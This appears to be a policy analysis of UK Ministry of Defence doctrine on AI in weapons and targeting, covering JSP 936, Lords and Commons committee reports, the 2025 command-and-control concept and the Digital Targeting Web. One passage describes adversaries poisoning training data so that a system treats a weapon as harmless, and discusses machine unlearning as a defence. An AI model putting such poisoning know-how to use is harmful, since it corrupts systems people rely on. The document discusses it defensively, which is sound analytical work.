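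JSP 936 is more specific than the Centre's call for "meaningful human accountability", because it sets out who must sign and what evidence they need. Its protection against decisions that are human in name only is weaker. In the earlier example, the officer sees a possible launcher and a high confidence score but not the second sensor's conflicting report. Under JSP 936, teams "should" identify other sources of information when AI advises an operator, and an expert "should" make extra checks when AI supports an important or risky decision. Neither step is compulsory, and neither guarantees the officer time to use what the check finds.

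The UK Ministry of Defence admitted that staff could not yet follow all of JSP 936. A cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that fell short had to understand the risk and plan how they would comply. The Ministry published the first findings on the senior officers in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) and introduced them as "the start of a journey".

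### The Lords ask again for a definition

Parliament returned to the 2018 dispute before JSP 936 came out. In December 2023, after a year-long inquiry, the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee published *Proceed with Caution*. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) observed that the committee's members came from the core of the country's political and security establishment and that their conclusions were "hardly radical".

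The committee defined a fully autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by the operator. It defined a partially autonomous system as one with varying degrees of autonomy in functions such as identification and engagement. The first definition resembles the American one in use since 2012, which Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, had contrasted with the UK's stricter one. The launcher-hunting aircraft would count as fully autonomous under the committee's definition.

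The committee wanted the government to embed human control at every stage from design to deployment, above all in selecting and attacking targets. It wanted operators to understand a system well enough to override it. It also wanted the government to show Parliament that its legal reviews could handle weapons that keep learning after deployment, and to set thresholds for when a weapon needs a new review.

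In its February 2024 reply, the government accepted most of the points on control and training but refused to adopt a definition. It agreed that a material change to a weapon would call for another review, but gave no threshold for what counts as material.

Its reason had changed since 2018, when it cited the lack of international agreement. It now feared that any official definition would become the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, which it called a "threat to UK Defence interests" during the war in Ukraine. It also objected that the committee's wording was based on what a system could do, so a ban using that wording might cover a weapon whose operators never let it act autonomously.

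That second objection has some force, since the same weapon can be acceptable under one set of limits and reckless under another. But it applies to a ban, which the government accepted the committee was not proposing. The refusal also means the UK has promised not to develop a category of weapon that it declines to define. In the Lords debate of April 2024, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), a speaker complained of having to make "inferential leaps" to work out the government's approach. The speaker understood that the government used NATO's definition of "autonomous", which left words such as "desired", "goals" and "unpredictable" open to interpretation.

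Seven months after that debate, the Ministry did describe autonomous systems in general, for JSP 936. Most of the description repeats the Centre's old definition almost word for word. The similarity is not evidence of the 2018 note's influence, because the note had only reproduced wording from 2011. In an important change, the Ministry no longer required a system to understand higher-level intent. The system need only be capable of "acting on high-level goal-setting provided by human operators", and it may contain machine learning. Existing software could meet that test, so the Ministry had dropped the most criticised part of the definition without announcing a new policy on weapons.

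### Can anyone test a flexible standard?

Critics and defenders of the Ministry's approach agree that the right amount of human control varies. The Lords committee called context-appropriate control "a difficult concept to define", and said it depends on the system's complexity, the operator's training, and where and for how long the weapon operates. The Ministry listed similar factors and suggested that a high-speed air defence system, or a weapon used at sea, might warrant more autonomy than one in a crowded city.

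A flexible standard can accommodate those differences and stay current as the technology changes. It can also cover systems other than weapons. In oral evidence published by the UK Parliament, Professor Noam Lubell preferred principles that apply to any system, however it is defined. Lubell pointed out that some of the danger may lie earlier in targeting, for example when software identifies an object. A strict rule about the moment of firing would miss an error made at that stage. A person who approved 200 strikes an hour would also satisfy the rule without judging any of them properly.

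The objection is that nobody can say what would breach the standard. JSP 936 resolves part of this by requiring each team to record, for every agreed use, where humans are involved and who is accountable, and to review this when the use changes. An auditor could therefore find that a team had failed to do so. But suppose the team responsible for the launcher-hunting aircraft records that an officer set a search area the size of a county and a time limit of three days. The team has completed its paperwork, and the auditor has no published figure to show that the control is too loose.

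The Ministry has options between a vague standard and requiring a person to approve every strike. It already requires teams to limit how a system behaves and suggests limits on place, time and function. It could publish maximum values for each class of weapon, stricter in cities than at sea, and let commanders ask for exceptions. These maximums would reduce flexibility somewhat, and an enemy might use them to work out how to avoid the weapon, so there is reason to keep some secret. A parliamentary committee with access to them could still check whether the forces had obeyed, whereas without them outsiders have to trust the Ministry's judgement of its own weapons.

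### Skills and cleared experts

The Ministry was slower to act on the Centre's practical warnings. The 2018 note warned that defence would struggle to find people with AI skills, and suggested a register of outside experts who already held security clearance. In its 2022 strategy the Ministry agreed, writing that it risked "a severe skills deficit" without quick action. It promised a skills framework, a head of the AI profession, secondments from industry, more specialist reservists and, where appropriate, licences for military AI operators. Secondments and reservists can bring in outside knowledge, but they do not give project teams a list of cleared experts to call at short notice.

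Progress was modest two years later. The Lords committee found that the Ministry offered AI specialists about half of what commercial firms paid. The government replied that it would shortly appoint someone to lead on AI talent, and it was still "exploring options" for a trade of AI-enabled operators. In November 2024 the Ministry acknowledged in JSP 936 that it had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role. The duties in JSP 936 depend heavily on qualified people, and an organisation without such profiles has little basis for deciding who is qualified.

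In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee said in *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) that defence too often treated AI as a novelty. The committee accepted that officials described AI as transformative but concluded that "the department does not behave as though this is the case", as The Stack's *MPs tell UK military to adopt fail fast mindset* reported. The committee urged the Ministry to give AI a larger place in military education and to make it easier for specialists to move between civilian and defence work.

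The obstacles it named included security clearance and complex procurement, both of which weigh most on small companies. One witness, Simona Soare of Lancaster University, estimated that small enterprises and start-ups made up 75 to 80 per cent of the sector, and that fewer than one in five start-ups lasted four years. If clearance takes a long time, a start-up may close before its engineers are allowed to see the problem they are supposed to solve. A register of cleared experts would have eased part of this difficulty, but it would not have helped a firm whose own staff lacked clearance.

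The Ministry wrote in its 2022 strategy that "a step change is urgently required". After the Strategic Defence Review of 2025, it set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to speed up adoption, and in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* it again called for "an urgent and decisive step change".

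## Later concepts for command and targeting, 2024 to 2026

The Ministry's AI policy mostly concerned how to test and approve individual systems. Software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets in headquarters raises a further problem, because it can shape an attack well before anyone launches a weapon. The Centre had treated command as a system of people and technology in Joint Concept Note 2/17, *Future of Command and Control*, which the Ministry has since withdrawn. The Centre wanted more agile headquarters and changes to military culture as well as to structures and processes.

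In 2024 the Centre was preparing a successor, and between February and May it released five short papers called concept information notes. *Command and control in the future* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024) describes them as unedited papers meant to introduce the themes of a fuller concept due late that year. The first two dealt with complexity and new ways of organising defence, the third with command and control (C2) as a capability, and the fifth with possible alternatives to C2. The fourth, released in May, was about how people and machines make decisions together.

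### What a machine understands

The fourth note called the growing use of human-machine teams in decision-making "inevitable, necessary, and desirable", but much of it gave reasons for caution. Drawing on neuroscience, it first argued that a machine could understand as people do only if it were conscious, which would take a different kind of computer from today's. Until artificial general intelligence arrives, it said, machines will gain and retain knowledge without understanding it.

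This is a philosophical position, and the writers offered no test to distinguish understanding from very competent behaviour. Their appeal to general intelligence doesn't quite fit the argument either. The Centre had defined general intelligence in 2018 by what a machine can do, and a machine might match people at every task without being conscious.

The paper also uses "autonomous" more broadly than the Centre's doctrine allowed. Its range of "fully autonomous" decision-making starts with machines that follow predefined rules, which doctrine called automated. The launcher-hunting aircraft from the earlier example would therefore count as autonomous, though at the lowest level. An unedited paper could not change doctrine, but people writing for the Centre had evidently stopped relying on the doctrinal definition.

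Their practical warnings hold whether or not machines can be conscious. A supervisor needs to know why a system recommended something, but even the people who build a neural network often cannot explain a particular output, and access to the source code may not help. Explaining outputs is harder when systems learn from one another, or when a supplier's intellectual property rights keep the training data secret.

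Language models also invent information. The writers reported that the best public model in April 2024 did so 2.5% of the time, and cited a theoretical argument that no such model can eliminate the problem. The argument rules out only a model that is right about everything, so the forces would still have to measure the error rate for a narrow job, such as recognising a vehicle, under realistic conditions.

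The note extends the Centre's 2018 warning about manipulated images to the data from which systems learn. An enemy who slips false examples into the training data can make a system treat a weapon as harmless. Developers might then try "machine unlearning", the removal of the bad data's influence. They can retrain the whole model without the bad data, which is thorough but expensive, or adjust the existing model, which is cheaper but may leave some of the influence behind. Unlearning can also damage a model, so an enemy might deliberately provoke it. The note describes the experimental methods as too uncertain for uses that could kill people.

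### How people and machines decide together

The paper places decisions on a continuum from people alone to machines alone. Where a decision belongs depends on the situation, the time and data available, the technology, the law, the risk and how much people trust the system.

At the human end of the spectrum, intuition allows quick responses in uncertain conditions, but mental shortcuts can mislead people when a situation is new. Military hierarchy may also bias decisions towards a senior officer's view. In the middle, people supply the goals, context and constraints, while machines process the data and recommend a course of action. At the machine end, a machine controls everything from collecting the data to acting on it.

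Trust helps determine how far a team moves along this range. The writers adopted a definition from research on organisations, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor them. A commander whose software has combined thousands of reports cannot check its output as easily as a driver can check a navigation instruction by looking for the street name.

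The writers expected trust to grow as machines showed that they could decide accurately, "inevitably leading to increased autonomy", although mistakes could quickly destroy that trust. "Inevitably" is too strong, since a commander can trust a system and still refuse to let it choose targets. But there is a real danger that a headquarters could drift towards machine decision-making through many small acts of trust, without anyone deciding that it should.

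The writers considered judging decisions only by their effects, which would treat people and machines alike, but thought this left out ethics and accountability. A decision that is acceptable by a machine's own measures may have results that people find unacceptable. Their example was the public outcry over civilian deaths associated with Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to identify Hamas targets. They also asked, but did not answer, how far back in an autonomous system's development the blame for a catastrophic failure would lie. Six months later, JSP 936 at least required named officials to accept the risk.

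### Command in the 2025 concept

The UK Ministry of Defence published the finished concept, *Developing Command and Control*, as Joint Capability Concept Note (JCCN) 1/25 on 8 September 2025, under the authority of the Director of the Integrated Warfare Centre. By then the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre had become Defence Futures. The concept lists the 2018 note and all five information notes among the publications that underpin it, though none of its footnotes cites the 2018 note.

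The Ministry started from the view that its existing C2 could not run a force that fights as one at sea, on land, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, together with NATO and civilian partners. Its remedy included AI, shared data, more adaptable command structures and smaller headquarters that an enemy would find harder to destroy.

The UK Ministry of Defence wanted people to "remain at the heart of C2" (command and control) to provide judgement, maintain ethical boundaries and keep things working when technology failed. It gave three examples of what AI might do for them, drawn from research by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). AI could model how other governments, groups or commanders are likely to respond to an action. It could combine a mission's aims with intelligence and planning assumptions, then suggest the conditions needed for success. It could also follow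 staff discussions, record the reasons for decisions and point out inconsistencies or relevant law.

The third use might help with the Centre's earlier worry about the "illusion of a human made decision". In the earlier example, a tool that compared the officer's reasoning with all the available evidence could flag the second sensor's conflicting report before the strike. But the tool would need to receive that report, and a filter that kept it from the officer might also keep it from the tool.

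The Ministry also expected algorithms to replace some C2 activities, with a person keeping "overall control and accountability". "Overall" control could mean that a commander approves a process, monitors its results and answers for them without examining each target. Elsewhere the Ministry called for "human-in-the-loop decision-making", which suggests closer involvement, but it did not define the phrase. It called relying solely on autonomous systems for military decisions an "unlikely (and unwanted) legal outcome".

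The OODA loop, which had organised a chapter of the 2018 note, lost its central place. The Ministry thought the loop suited situations in which cause and effect are fairly predictable. For less predictable ones it proposed a cycle called ADAPT:

- **Assess:** gather data and make sense of it.
- **Diagnose:** work out what kind of situation this is and which partners are involved.
- **Approach:** choose a way of commanding that suits both.
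- **Project:** carry out coordinated activities.
- **Tune:** watch the effects and adjust.

In a complex situation, commanders would try something, see what happened and build on whatever worked. The Ministry wanted these trials to be "safe to fail" where possible, meaning that the organisation could tolerate the failure. That is sensible advice for rerouting supplies or testing a new arrangement with an ally. It is poor advice for air strikes, because a failed trial may harm civilians, who have not been asked what they would tolerate. The Ministry offered ADAPT only as a starting point and did not discuss this difficulty.

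| | 2018 note | 2025 concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks ahead to | 2035 | About 2030 |
| AI covered | Narrow AI only | No stated limit |
| Model of decision-making | OODA loop | ADAPT cycle |
| Trust in machines | Four sources of trust, with testing to support them | Almost no discussion |
| Human role | Assess risk in context and vary each machine's autonomy | Keep overall control and accountability |

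The later concepts left out some of the 2018 note's most useful detail, including the problem of late handover. The closest the Ministry came was to call for regular exercises with poor communications and limited data, which would at least maintain older skills. It also wanted staff who could "critically engage" with new technology, but did not explain how they would learn when to overrule it.

The 2025 concept also drops the restriction to narrow AI without comment. It makes no assumption about general AI, even though its listed foundations include *Global Strategic Trends: Out to 2055*, the Ministry's long-range forecast. The Ministry instead limited the concept by date, calling any account of C2 beyond 2030 "highly speculative" because technical change would probably invalidate its assumptions. A date is easier to apply than a definition of general intelligence, but it gives no protection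 if the important change comes before 2030.

### The Digital Targeting Web

One proposal in the concept, a "digital targeting web", was already government policy. The web was meant to quickly link data from any sensor to any weapon, with AI helping to identify targets. The Ministry had announced the programme in May 2025. The Strategic Defence Review, published the next month, called for a web in 2027, and the government promised a basic working version in 2026.

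Maria Eagle, then a defence minister, described the web as an "ecosystem" that would connect the forces' many separate targeting systems, in a June 2025 parliamentary answer headed *Military Intelligence* (2025). In a hypothetical example from POST, Parliament's science and technology office, a ground radar detects what may be an enemy tank. The system alerts a commander to a nearby reconnaissance drone, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the target to the best weapon within reach. Today those steps may involve several networks that cannot exchange data.

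The Army is building part of the targeting web through Project Asgard, the Navy through its Maritime Fighting Web and the RAF through a system called NEXUS. Asgard uses AI to connect sensors with weapons such as artillery and aims to make the Army "ten times more lethal", according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*. But in January 2026 another minister, Luke Pollard, said that the basic version of the wider web would, in outline, digitise selected targeting processes.

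The government announced £1 billion for the web in 2025, but POST warned in May 2026 that the funding depended on a delayed Defence Investment Plan. The plan came out that summer. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote that the plan allocated more than $6.6 billion by 2030 to autonomous systems, a category much broader than targeting software. Drone Wars UK reported that Asgard would receive significant funding.

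Computer Weekly named Oracle, BT, Faculty AI, Plextek and Deloitte among the companies that have won contracts for the software. The Ministry awarded the work through a purchasing framework called Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence, which it described as the main delivery route for Asgard.

The military case for the web is strong if British forces have to fight an opponent who can find and strike them quickly. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, argued that the web could help the forces find and attack targets faster and work more closely with NATO. It also argued that a single practical purpose could bring order to the Ministry's scattered digital systems, which earlier reforms had struggled to connect. RUSI judged the foundations strong but found gaps in how the Ministry was carrying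 out the plan.

Its conditions for success are mostly organisational. The programme's leaders need enough authority to align budgets across defence. Industry needs published technical standards and clearer funding signals. The Ministry also has to fix shortages of digital skills and test the connections in realistically sized exercises, measuring what happens on the battlefield as well as whether data arrives. These conditions are demanding, since POST noted that the Digital Backbone, the shared infrastructure on which the web relies, was behind schedule.

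The 2025 concept also leaves a gap on the C2 requirements for targeting. The Ministry listed them as a possible subject for further work but did not commit to studying them. It was therefore buying parts of the web without having published how command over it should work.

### "Autonomous by default"

On 13 November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on Ministry slides that described targeting as "autonomous by default, human by exception". It also reported that the Ministry's AI ethics panel had not met for a year.

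The Ministry's public position on the web keeps people more closely involved, but its wording is careless. In *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, a guide for industry, the UK Ministry of Defence told companies to "assume automation; prove trust". It wanted software to find potential targets in data from every source and present them automatically. On human-machine teaming, it wrote that "humans need to remain in the loop", but the same sentence continues with "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this gives the decisions to the machines. The Ministry almost certainly meant the reverse, because in its accompanying scenario AI recommends targets and human operators check them against the rules of engagement. The mistake is still unfortunate because the document tells suppliers what to build.

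The slides may match or depart from the Centre's thinking, depending on which parts of targeting they cover. The Centre's scheme of variable autonomy left routine, low-risk work to machines. Under that scheme, machines could automatically collect images, match tracks and move data between headquarters, with people stepping in when something went wrong. For these steps, "human by exception" is a blunt summary of what the Centre proposed in 2018.

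Choosing to attack is different because the Centre had said that assessing risk in context would remain a human responsibility, and a strike that may kill civilians is rarely low-risk. An exception also needs a trigger, and a confident misidentification, like that of the panda, does not provide one. Applying the phrase to decisions to strike therefore departs from both the Centre's account and the 2025 concept's human-in-the-loop decisions.

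It is easier to reconcile with Ministry policy, because the standard of context-appropriate human involvement allows people to control a weapon by setting its limits beforehand. In some circumstances, a weapon could therefore attack by default while an officer intervened only occasionally. Drone Wars UK, in *Killing By Code*, called that standard "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The criticism goes a little far, since JSP 936 requires teams to record where people are involved. But the standard can fit both the slides and the Challenge Book, so it gives a supplier little guidance on which to follow.

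The ethics panel's inactivity also meant that the Ministry lost a source of outside challenge during the year in which it was turning the web from a concept into contracts. Work could lawfully continue without the panel because, under JSP 936, officials and ministers approve risky projects.

Speed is the main pressure towards "human by exception". RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* cited reports that the United States carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of its attack on Iran in February 2026, or about one every 48 seconds. It also quoted a European general who wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day. If one person spent ten minutes checking each target, the checks would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. One-minute checks would take just over six shifts, but the reviewer would hardly have time to notice that a report was out of date.

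RUSI recommended clear frameworks for meaningful human control alongside faster targeting. It also picked out one of the web's principles, which UK Defence Journal quoted as "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo". Lawyers can save commanders time by settling rules and protected sites in advance, and clear authority prevents delays caused by confusion. But some checks are useful because they can stop an attack, and a team ordered never to slow the process will find those checks hard to defend.

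The same tension affects software updates. The Challenge Book calls for automated assessments of each change, so that the people responsible for safety don't have to wait for long assurance procedures. Automated tests could catch many faults earlier than a committee would. But they could also pass a series of minor updates one at a time, so someone has to decide when those updates add up to a material change, after which JSP 936 requires a new ethical assessment.

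A strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab is a troubling recent example. Cole and Wilkinson wrote that the US attack allegedly relied on out-of-date data, and that an AI algorithm reportedly identified the target before human oversight failed to catch the error. In *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, Drone Wars UK quoted a Bloomberg investigation which found that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets in days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts.

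These accounts do not establish how much the AI was to blame, since old data can also mislead a purely human team. But they do count against the assumption that human approval is enough. People were in the loop at Minab, and a British approval requirement would not have prevented the same mistake unless the reviewers also had time and a separate, current source of information. Cole and Wilkinson wanted Britain to make testing mandatory and to be open about how it uses military AI. Tests of the targeting web would have to include the reviewers, working at the pace the Ministry expects in war, with some wrong targets deliberately mixed in with the right ones.
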